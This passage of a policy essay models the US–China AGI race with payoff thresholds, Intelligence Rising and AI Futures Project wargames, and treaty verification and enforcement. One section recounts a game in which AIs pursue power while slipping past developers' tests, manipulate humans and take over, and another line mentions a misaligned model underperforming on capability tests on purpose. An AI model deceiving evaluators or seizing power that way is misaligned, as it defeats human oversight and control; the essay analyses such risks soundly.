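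Tan also explains how concern for safety can speed up a race. If a country thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, deploying first is worth another 20 points in this example. The more the country fears a catastrophe, the bigger this bonus becomes. Alphabet's player reasoned similarly in the February 2021 game of Intelligence Rising, when the company broke the Singapore Agreement.

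The two models are more similar than they appear. In RAND's model, as in Tan's, the shared harm makes no difference to a country whose rival accelerates, since it suffers that harm either way. The harm discourages racing only if the rival might restrain itself. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way and countries expect their rivals to accelerate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether both countries could still stop, and Tan's result doesn't show that they couldn't.

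Tan expects verification to ease the race early on, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind has time to work on safety. Near the end, verification could have the opposite effect, because a country that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of it for the rivals to wait as long as a planner acting for both countries would.

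### When each side can sabotage the other

In Philip Root's model for RAND, both countries end up sabotaging each other. The model is a prisoner's dilemma in its simplest form, because each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the mere threat of sabotage would be enough.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can instead support cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The results probably differ because their model includes steady returns from cautious development, which a country would lose by cheating, while in Root's model a country weakened by sabotage in one round may be easier to attack in the next.

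Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. Even then, Root concludes only that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Two governments might agree to keep AGI away from terrorists and smaller states while continuing to race each other.

### Which table fits

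Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes his argument that governments worried enough to take safety seriously would also realise that a country a few months behind might never catch up. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A country that kept its promise would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. In terms of the payoff table, both men think that *b* is very high and that a response to cheating would come too late.

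Other work gives reasons to take this seriously. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a side that extended its lead by automating AI research could interfere with its rivals' projects and build a decisive military advantage. RAND researchers have modelled how a leader could more slowly gain a "decisive economic advantage" by using its AI widely and reinvesting the profits in better AI, until its rivals could never catch up.

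*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that the value of winning has to be weighed against the chance of losing control. Let *W* be the value of winning and *H* the harm from losing control, both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the probability that the winner loses control is below

*W* / (*W* + *H*)

Ash believes the probability of losing control would have to be well above 50 per cent for deterrence to work. That is roughly right if losing control is only as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, any probability above 10 per cent is enough to make the race a trust dilemma. But a reader of the essay points out that a leader might hope AI will end ageing in time to save them, which would make winning quickly much more valuable.

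In this model, the fear of defeat can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose the winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, which would be nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once it is 44 per cent sure its rival will too. If losing the race is three times as bad as that, it has to be 62 per cent sure. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification, even if it doesn't make an agreement irrational.

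Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because they doubt that AGI would let one side dominate a rival only slightly behind, and argue that theft or sabotage could stop the leader from getting much further ahead.

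They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but only barely. With their final numbers the threshold is exactly 1, so a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does equally well either way, and a state with any doubt should race. Their own arguments could support a lower threshold, since a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the payoff for racing alone by another point, the threshold would fall to a half. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, but their size also affects how much verification an agreement needs.

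### Whether China is racing

China's aims affect both *q* and the payoffs. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a two-sided race powerful but misleading, because Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption, and the use of AI in cars, phones, and robots. Some Chinese executives do talk about AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

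Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) takes the opposite view, describing frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as inseparable pillars of policy. Its evidence includes the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025. But Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that this plan never mentions AGI. Gong explained that Beijing understands the importance of AGI but puts more emphasis on adoption. The two accounts are compatible if support for better models in general counts as work towards AGI.

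The evidence shifted slightly in March 2026 with China's new five-year plan. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), it is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the plan calls on the country to "explore" AGI's development, among many other goals for AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and sees striking similarities to America's plan, since both aim to speed up AI and treat it as crucial to strategic competition. This is good evidence that Beijing wants to compete in AI, but a call to "explore" AGI is weak evidence of a national race to build it.

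China's behaviour also doesn't clearly show whether it has chosen not to race or lacks the means to. Brookings attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of advanced chips and money, so China might race if it got more chips.

Even if China isn't racing, the United States might still start a race. Suppose we adapt the RAND example so that the two countries value coming first differently, and the shared cost is 20 points. The Americans still see an 80-point difference between first and second place, so their *G* is 24 and racing is their best choice whatever China does. The Chinese expect to copy the technology and see a difference of only 20 points, so their *G* is 6. They would hold back if they were more than 30 per cent sure that the Americans would too. But they can see that the Americans will race, which makes racing worth 6 points more to them than holding back. Both countries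 therefore race, although only the United States faced a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a self-fulfilling race for a similar reason. In 2025, they didn't think the countries were racing to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. They decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

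The threshold formula leaves out this influence because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma at the start, but the rival can watch and respond. If the rival holds back 80 per cent of the time when we do and 20 per cent of the time when we race, restraint is worth 3.2 points on average and racing 2.6. A government should therefore hold back if it believes its example has this much influence, and race if it believes its rival has already decided.

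## What agreements did inside the games

Few games of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually tried to cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still think that treaties with strict verification, built on years of growing trust, offer the best chance of a good ending. Their view is consistent with these results, because an agreement that often fails can still be better than a race, depending on how often it fails and how much damage a failure does.

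### Four kinds of agreement

Sharing safety research is the easiest agreement to accept because nobody has to slow down or give up a lead. The Singapore Agreement in the February 2021 game began as a pledge to publish all safety results, and the American team later added a commitment to stop work on more powerful AI.

A team can exploit such an arrangement by using everyone else's safety research while its own researchers work on capabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't expect laboratories and states to contribute equally, but they think the arrangement is worth having even if only some of them contribute. A simple calculation supports this view. If two rivals each deploy a system with a 70 per cent chance of being safe, there is a 49 per cent chance that both systems are safe. If the leader shares research that raises the rival's chance to 80 per cent, the joint chance rises to 56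 per cent. The leader would gain no more by improving its own system by the same amount, so sharing is worthwhile even if the rival shares nothing in return. But both sides are still in a hurry, and the runner-up still has reason to fear the leader's success.

In a slowdown, each side keeps its own project but limits its pace, which reduces the hurry and lets safety work keep up. In a joint project, the rivals build one system together, so only one system has to be safe. If each system has the same 70 per cent chance of being safe, that alone raises the chance of a good outcome from 49 to 70 per cent. The partners then have to decide who controls the system, and each may suspect the other of running a second project in secret.

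A pause before AGI stops work at a chosen level. Games frequently went better when players paused, but a pause leaves open how it will end, and the world keeps making chips in the meantime. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He warned that if a pause broke down, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had, and the new race could be much faster than the one they had avoided.

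An autonomy guarantee is a promise by whoever builds the most advanced AI first to leave the rival state's independence and form of government intact. It gives the runner-up less reason to attack, but it doesn't slow development or make any system safer, so an accident with the leader's AI could still destroy a state that was sure of its independence. A pause slows development, but without a guarantee the runner-up may spend the whole pause preparing for the day it ends.

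### Talks in the last turn

Negotiations near the end of a game usually failed. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, these negotiations were more common when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders realistically. Sometimes the two states hurriedly drafted an agreement, but often a team then broke it and the game ended in a cyber or military conflict.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. By the last turn, the leader is one step from winning, so it gives up more by waiting than it would have earlier, and the runner-up has less to offer in return. Neither knows what the other has done in secret, and nobody has built an inspection system to find out. Even the Singapore Agreement, after six years of game time, lost its ban on hacking in the rush to sign. Teams that start talking in the last turn have at most two years of game time and about half an hour of real time.

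Players could have prepared earlier but seldom did. They rarely prioritized audits of the laboratories pursuing RTAI, even though most teams secretly did things they condemned in public. The rules help explain this, because a team that uses one of its two policy actions on inspectors makes everyone safer but gets no closer to winning.

Agreements were more likely to succeed when governments controlled their companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalisation, especially together with an international agreement, solved the coordination problem most effectively. Nationalisation reduces the number of parties that can cheat. A nationalised Alphabet, for instance, could not have broken the Singapore Agreement on its own. But even in the few games that combined state control with a treaty, deception could undo the agreement in the endgame and lead to fighting.

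### The defection check

Facilitators have an optional rule, the defection check, for finding out whether a treaty holds. It works as follows.

1. **Treaty.** The teams agree on an AI treaty. The United States and China lead it, and the companies support it.
2. **Difficulty.** The facilitator considers how much effort the teams have put into verification and indicates how easy it would be to cheat.
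3. **Secret choice.** The facilitator privately asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect. No party knows what the others have answered.
4. **Resolution.** The facilitator decides what follows from the answers. An attempt to cheat can fail.

The second step rewards teams that worked on verification earlier in the game. An invented example using the game's usual dice illustrates how much this might matter. Suppose a team puts three dice into a secret project. If the treaty has no inspectors, the facilitator requires one success, and the team has a 70 per cent chance of rolling it. If the teams spent several actions on inspections in earlier turns, the facilitator requires two successes, and the chance falls to 26 per cent.

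Verification also discourages teams from trying to cheat, because they learn how hard it will be before they decide. A team that would gain as much from a successful breach as it would lose from a failed one should cheat when its chance of success is 70 per cent and comply when it is 26 per cent. A treaty that teams sign in the last turn gets little of this protection, because they have had no time to build inspections.

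Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team with significant AI resources usually defected. Such a team has the most to gain from defecting because its secret research is the most likely to succeed. In one of their examples, a Microsoft team signs a treaty not to advance the frontier until all the safety research is complete, then continues the forbidden research in secret.

The check probably makes defection look more common than it really would be. The facilitator offers each team the chance to cheat, so even a team that had never thought of breaking the treaty has to consider it. The session is nearly over, and the rules include no joint victory, so a team that complies may be giving up its only way to win. A real government would have to organise a secret project, keep hundreds of people quiet, and live with the consequences if one of them talked.

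But the check treats each party as a single decision-maker. A real country has several AI companies and more than one security agency, and any of them might cheat without asking the president.

### When everyone complies

Full compliance with an agreement doesn't guarantee a good ending in Intelligence Rising, because the facilitator typically still rolls dice to decide how the game ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the roll represents the remaining problems of governing the technology effectively across the world and finding safety methods that work. Two governments could both keep an agreement and still make the same technical mistake.

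People who favour a real-world agreement also expect this risk to remain. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in 2026, describes "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Countries would ban rapid self-improvement by AI, publish their research on the most advanced systems, and let companies in several countries reach a similar level. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe if something like Plan A happens, but supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

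### Why the loser's independence matters

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to see autonomy guarantees as often necessary because good safety work did not stop runners-up in the race from attacking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider a guarantee critical when a single radically transformative AI (RTAI) system is likely to dominate. The guarantee has to protect both democratic and non-democratic governments, so leaders on each side must accept that a form of government they oppose may last indefinitely.

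This is a form of reassurance, which Karl Mueller describes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues as one of three ways to avert an attack. A leader can protect its project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the runner-up by making peace more attractive, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology. Protection and threats make an attack less rewarding, but they don't change what the runner-up expects to happen if it leaves the leader alone.

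The runner-up also has to believe the promise. Suppose it values remaining independent after losing the race at 60 points, coming under the winner's control at 0, and attacking at 30, including the damage from a war. If *g* is the chance that the winner keeps its promise, holding back is worth 60*g*, so the runner-up should hold back when *g* is above 50 per cent. If better defences reduce the value of an attack to 15 points, *g* only has to be above 25 per cent. A leader can therefore make up for some distrust by protecting its project, as long as the protection doesn't look like preparation for domination.

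Such a promise is hard to believe because the winner must keep it when nobody can force it to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China has promised to let Western states build their own RTAI, perhaps with some restrictions, and then builds RTAI first. They argue that to stop China from going back on its word, developers would have to build the guarantee into the AI systems themselves, and the other side would have to watch the work closely enough to confirm it. Rivals have never cooperated to that degree on their most sensitive military technology.

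The parties would also have to agree on what they were guaranteeing. Beijing doesn't accept that Taiwan is a separate state, each Korean government claims the other's territory, and Russia is trying to annex parts of its neighbours. A promise to respect every state's independence would require some governments to give up current aims. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't know whether the danger from AI would be enough to change those governments' minds.

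The evidence that guarantees are necessary is the facilitators' impression of games that mostly had no agreement. The facilitators did not compare similar games with and without an agreement. The rules could also make guarantees seem less useful than they are. They allowed no joint victory, so players who were losing the race might attack despite a guarantee that might reassure a real government in the same position.

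### Who proposes the pause

A player in two of the AI Futures Project's games reported that a pause succeeded when the United States led it and failed when China did. In the first game, which resembled Plan A, the American government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was competent and worried, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their characters would, and the AIs won easily.

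The player attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and international influence. If it refused to negotiate, it would probably win the race, though with some risk that AI would take over. China would probably lose, so when the United States offered a pause, China was happy with almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care about the risk. China couldn't even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

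The same invented values as before illustrate the difference, with 100 points for winning, 20 for coming second and 0 for a disaster. In this example, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of coming first, and an agreement gives the two countries 100 points to divide. The worried government puts the risk of disaster in a race at 50 per cent, and the other at 10 per cent. Each accepts only a deal that it considers better than racing.

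| Who is worried | Least the United States will accept | Least China will accept | Points left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 32 | 26 |
| China | 76 | 18 | 6 |

A deal is possible in both cases, but when only China is worried, China can get at most 24 of the 100 points. The Chinese government in the second game would have found such a deal hard to sign, because it considered American dominance unacceptable. China had a reason to want an agreement because it was more careful than the leader, but that caution gave it no way to get one.

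The scenario starts about nine months before superintelligence, so China also had too little time to close the gap in computing power before negotiating, even if it put all its resources into doing so. Kokotajlo agreed that China's position was difficult, but thought its players could have been bolder and pushed harder for a deal early in the game. He wanted to play again to see whether China could win that way.

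The AI made an agreement harder to reach. It sought power within certain ethical limits, and the American companies missed this because they mainly tested for outrageous behaviour that it would have avoided. American officials therefore had less evidence that might have changed their minds. The AIs were also persuasive, and they used conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. At one point, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important, because each month's output from its chip factories was now larger relative to the computing power that remained.

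All this comes from one player's account of two games. The AI's goals came from a random draw, so a more dangerous AI in the second game could explain part of the result. The players may also have been better at one scenario than the other. The bargaining-power explanation is more convincing than the results, because it follows from who is ahead and doesn't depend on chance.

The first game also assumed the hardest part, an American government that wants to pause. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this objection to the published plan, arguing that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The people who wrote the plan think it unlikely to happen, with estimates that Rodriguez and Cox report as 5 to 20 per cent and Friedman reports as 3 to 15 per cent. The first game is therefore evidence about what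 might follow from American leadership, but not about how likely that leadership is. Kokotajlo advises the United States to regulate its companies first and then invite China to do the same. He thinks this would slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work.

### How much cheating an agreement can survive

Suppose the probability of a good outcome is 0.9 if both sides keep an agreement, 0.3 if one side secretly breaks it, and 0.49 in an open race. These figures are invented, though 0.49 matches the earlier example of two rivals that each deploy a system. A secret breach is worse than an open race because the honest side has slowed down and is unprepared, the cheater can't ask outsiders to check its work, and discovery of the breach may start a war.

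If *d* is the chance that someone defects, the agreement ends well with probability

0.9(1 − *d*) + 0.3*d* = 0.9 − 0.6*d*

This is better than 0.49 as long as *d* is below 0.41/0.6, or about 68 per cent. So with these figures, the rivals should make the agreement even if they think it more likely than not that somebody will break it.

In Intelligence Rising, somebody "usually" broke the agreement. If "usually" means 60 per cent of the time, the agreement ends well in 54 per cent of cases and is better than the race. If it means 80 per cent, the agreement ends well in only 42 per cent of cases and the race is better. The record of the games is too vague to show which was better.

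However, inspectors may stop some attempts to cheat in time for the agreement to survive. If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone tries to cheat and inspectors stop a third of attempts, the chance of a successful breach is about 53 per cent, and the agreement ends well 58 per cent of the time. Fairly modest inspections would be enough to make the agreement worthwhile.

The limit also depends on the other three figures.

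| Agreement kept | Agreement secretly broken | Open race | Agreement is better if the chance of defection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 100% |

In the third row, everyone keeps the agreement, but it does little for safety. In the fourth, the leader expects to deploy alone, with a 70 per cent chance that its system is safe. It would need far more confidence in its rival before giving up the race. In the last row, neither side loses anything by trying an agreement, because if it is broken they return to the race they would have had anyway.

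Plan A aims for something like that last row. Rodriguez and Cox describe two options. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or both could build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing, preferably without killing anyone. Neither would then enter the new race with the extra chips that make a failed pause so dangerous. This works only if both sides discover the breach in time, and a government might hesitate to give its rival such a switch.

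The plan puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent, according to Friedman. If every such failure were as bad as a secret breach, the agreement in the example would still end well 61 per cent of the time. An open collapse might do less harm than a secret breach, because both sides would know they were racing again.

More signatories mean more possible cheaters. If each party decides independently, the chance that at least one defects reaches 68 per cent when two parties each have about a 44 per cent chance of defecting, or when four parties, as in Intelligence Rising, each have about a 25 per cent chance. A treaty that leaves companies out has fewer members who can break it, but the companies can then legally continue their research, as they did under the Singapore Agreement.

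A longer pause also gives parties more opportunities to cheat. Suppose the rivals are building one system together and it has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe. Each turn of safety work halves that chance but carries a fixed risk of a breach. After a breach, the chance of a good ending is 30 per cent. The table shows the chance of a good ending for pauses of different lengths.

| Turns of pause | 5% risk of breach per turn | 10% risk | 20% risk |
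|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 70% |
| 3 | 87% | 78% | 64% |
| 4 | 85% | 75% | 58% |

The best pause lasts three turns when the risk of a breach is 5 per cent per turn, two turns at 10 per cent, and one at 20 per cent. The first turns of safety work remove most of the danger, while the total risk of a breach grows with every turn. Rivals who can't watch each other well should therefore plan a short pause and work intensively on safety during it. A longer pause makes sense only if they first make cheating harder.

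## What would make an agreement between the United States and China binding

The failures of agreements in the games suggest that a binding one would have to start before the endgame, make breaches visible and give them serious consequences, assure the loser's survival, and outlast a change of government. As of December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but none of their announced agreements limited how either country develops AI.

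### Starting before the endgame

Inspections take time to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible, but even this could take up to two years to arrange. If talks began a year before someone could build AGI, the inspectors might arrive too late.

Governments seldom accept painful limits while they still doubt the danger. They might find it easier to sign a conditional agreement, which starts inspections at once but imposes limits only when AI passes an agreed threshold. The threshold could be an amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips and how long they run. But developers keep getting better models from the same computation, so a fixed figure would become less useful over time. Tests of what a model can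 do, such as how much AI research it can carry out alone, measure danger more directly. However, a developer could train its model to do badly on them, and a misaligned model might do badly on purpose.

Either kind of threshold requires shared definitions. In July 2026, Paul Triolo expected the first official talks to focus on defining basic terms, including "frontier model", according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

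### Making breaches visible

A limit on training is easier to check than most promises about AI, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, along with buildings, cooling and electricity.

Inspectors could start by counting chips. Very few factories can make the best ones, so the parties could register each chip as it leaves the factory, record its owner and location, and check a random sample in person. This would be harder for chips that companies have already sold. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a chip's location who is using it. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations trying to get access to restricted American chips through cloud services. *Artificial Intelligence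 Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites both cases as evidence of how poorly existing controls work. A full count would also have to include the chips that Huawei makes in China, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into Chinese factories.

A rough calculation shows how accurately inspectors would have to count chips. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. If each of the missing 50,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If only 1,000 were missing, the same run would take almost eight years. Inspectors can therefore tolerate only a small number of missing chips. But if better methods cut the computation required by two-thirds each year, after two years those 1,000 chips could achieve the same result in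 less than a year. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to inspect.

Inspectors could also watch the data centres. The parties could jointly monitor the entrances to stop anyone from moving chips in or out, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile factories under the START arms control treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that data centres already have fences and security cameras, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing data centres with their design plans, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear plants, to find hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

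These checks show where the chips are, but not what they are computing. Inspectors would need to look at the work itself to find out, and a company would worry that they might steal its model. Measuring electricity use is less intrusive, and it may show whether a site is training a model or serving customers. Training often keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand. The two are difficult to tell apart if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. An operator could also disguise training by running other work alongside it. And a data centre full of AI systems doing research might look as if it were serving customers.

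False alarms would be common too. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres is cheating, and power monitoring catches 90 per cent of cheaters but also flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. The monitoring would flag about ten innocent sites, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Inspectors could use power data to decide where to look, but a government could hardly punish its rival on that evidence alone.

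Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared data centres. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 50,000 chips use 70 megawatts. Infrared satellites might well detect the heat, though a government could try to hide it by building underground or next to a steelworks. Data centres also need many specialised parts besides chips, so agencies could study suppliers' records. They could also search news reports and social media for signs of construction. Sometimes they couldn't publish their evidence without exposing a source. An agreement should let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice, so that an accusation doesn't depend on secret evidence.

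*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends six layers of verification, so that a cheater who evades one may still be caught by another. If each layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, all six together would have an 88 per cent chance. At 10 per cent each, the combined chance would be only 47 per cent. In the trust dilemmas calculated earlier, inspectors had to find 50 per cent of all secret projects in some cases and 90 per cent in others. However, the layers aren't fully independent, because a government that made its own chips and installed them in a hidden bunker would evade several at once.

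### Making breaches costly

Detection is of little use if the cheater doesn't mind being caught. Let *s* be the chance of discovering a breach in time to respond, *B* the benefit of a breach that nobody discovers, and *L* the loss when somebody does. Cheating doesn't pay if

*L* > *B* × (1 − *s*)/*s*

| Chance of timely discovery | Smallest penalty that deters, compared with the benefit |
|---|---|
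| 20% | 4 times as large |
| 50% | Equally large |
| 80% | One-quarter as large |
| 95% | About one-twentieth as large |

If a government expects AGI to bring lasting dominance, the benefit of cheating may be greater than any tariff could offset. The response to a violation would then have to stop the secret project, or at least let the honest side catch up. The switches in Plan A, which would let each country disable the other's new data centres, are meant to do this.

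The most obvious penalty the United States could impose is cutting off China's supply of chips, but it has already done much of this. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The best chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China is building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threatening to withhold chips would work only if China were receiving chips it wanted, so the United States would first have to sell it better ones, which would help China in the race if the agreement failed.

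Governments may also lack the will to impose a penalty. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and did nothing that would have stopped it, so better inspections would not have helped. An agreement could reduce this danger by specifying the response to each kind of breach in advance, so that leaders don't have to find the will to choose one during a crisis.

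### A complete draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article I bars parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence by any means, or trying to. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VII provides for checks on how parties use their chips, for example by monitoring power use, heat and networking.

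MIRI compares the draft with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The NPT limits a threat that already exists, and it has survived some failures. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence from ever being built, and thinks that even one violation anywhere would be too many. The agreement also has to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. Since nobody knows exactly how much training that would take, the limits would have to be well below the level that experts think is dangerous.

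The draft's most forceful clause requires each party to assist, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the agreement. It would create consequences for countries that break the agreement or stay out of it, but "reasonable" could cover anything from sanctions to an attack. The United States and China might disagree about which of these they had accepted, particularly if the country outside the agreement was an ally of one of them.

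The draft does well on timing and visibility. It also avoids the question of the loser's survival, because nobody wins while the ban lasts. Its greatest weakness is political, since both governments would have to give up the technology they are competing for, and the leader would give up more. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither government has adopted either draft.

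### Assuring the loser's survival

A promise about what the winner will do after building AGI is much harder to enforce than a limit on training. If a government breaks a training limit, its rival can still respond by resuming its own project, cutting off trade or sabotaging the data centre. Once one state has a militarily decisive AGI, the other may have no effective response, even to an obvious breach of the promise.

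Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a state would gain 60 points if its secret training succeeded and lose 50 if its rival caught it, which happens 60 per cent of the time. On average, cheating loses 6 points. After the state has built AGI, dominating its rival is worth only 30 points, and everybody sees it happen. But if the rival can now inflict a loss of only 5, the state gains 25 by breaking its promise, so the penalty is too small to deter it even though detection is certain.

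The loser's independence is also much harder to define and measure than a limit on training. The parties can write a training limit as a number of operations, and inspectors can detect a breach before training finishes. But if the winner's AI ran most of the loser's economy or wrote most of its news, the two governments might disagree about whether the loser was still independent, and by then it would be too late to do anything about it.

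Negotiators could avoid this problem by replacing the promise with arrangements that both sides can check beforehand. If Fearon is right about how hard it is to disarm a nuclear power, each country could keep weapons that would survive an attack, so the loser could still defend itself. The rivals could also stay at a similar level of capability, as Plan A proposes, so that neither has to depend on the other's goodwill. Or they could build the guarantee into the AI systems while the other side watches, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest. MIRI's ban would remove the need for a promise while it lasted, but the parties would have to settle the same question once they decided that superintelligence was no longer premature.

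### Outlasting a change of government

When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told him that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The remark was friendly, but a lasting agreement can't depend on who is in charge. Trump's party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see Washington's shifting politics as one of the threats to the improved relationship.

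If each American president had a 70 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the agreement would have only a 34 per cent chance of surviving three presidencies. A formal treaty might improve those odds, because two-thirds of the Senate has to approve it, so senators from both parties would share responsibility for it. But the Senate approved the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by a large majority, and Trump still withdrew from it in 2019.

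Physical arrangements may last longer than signed commitments. If a country had to give a year's notice before leaving, and inspectors stayed in its data centres for that year, the other side would have time to prepare. US laws could bind companies whoever was president, at least until Congress repealed them. China has no comparable elections, but its leaders could also change their minds, and it has no independent court or legislature to stop them. Both sides therefore have a reason to want an agreement that would hold for a while even if the other acted in bad faith.

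### Talks up to December 2026

In 2024, after working-level talks in Geneva, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal both governments can share without giving anything up.

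In July, American commerce officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and complained about distillation. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports.

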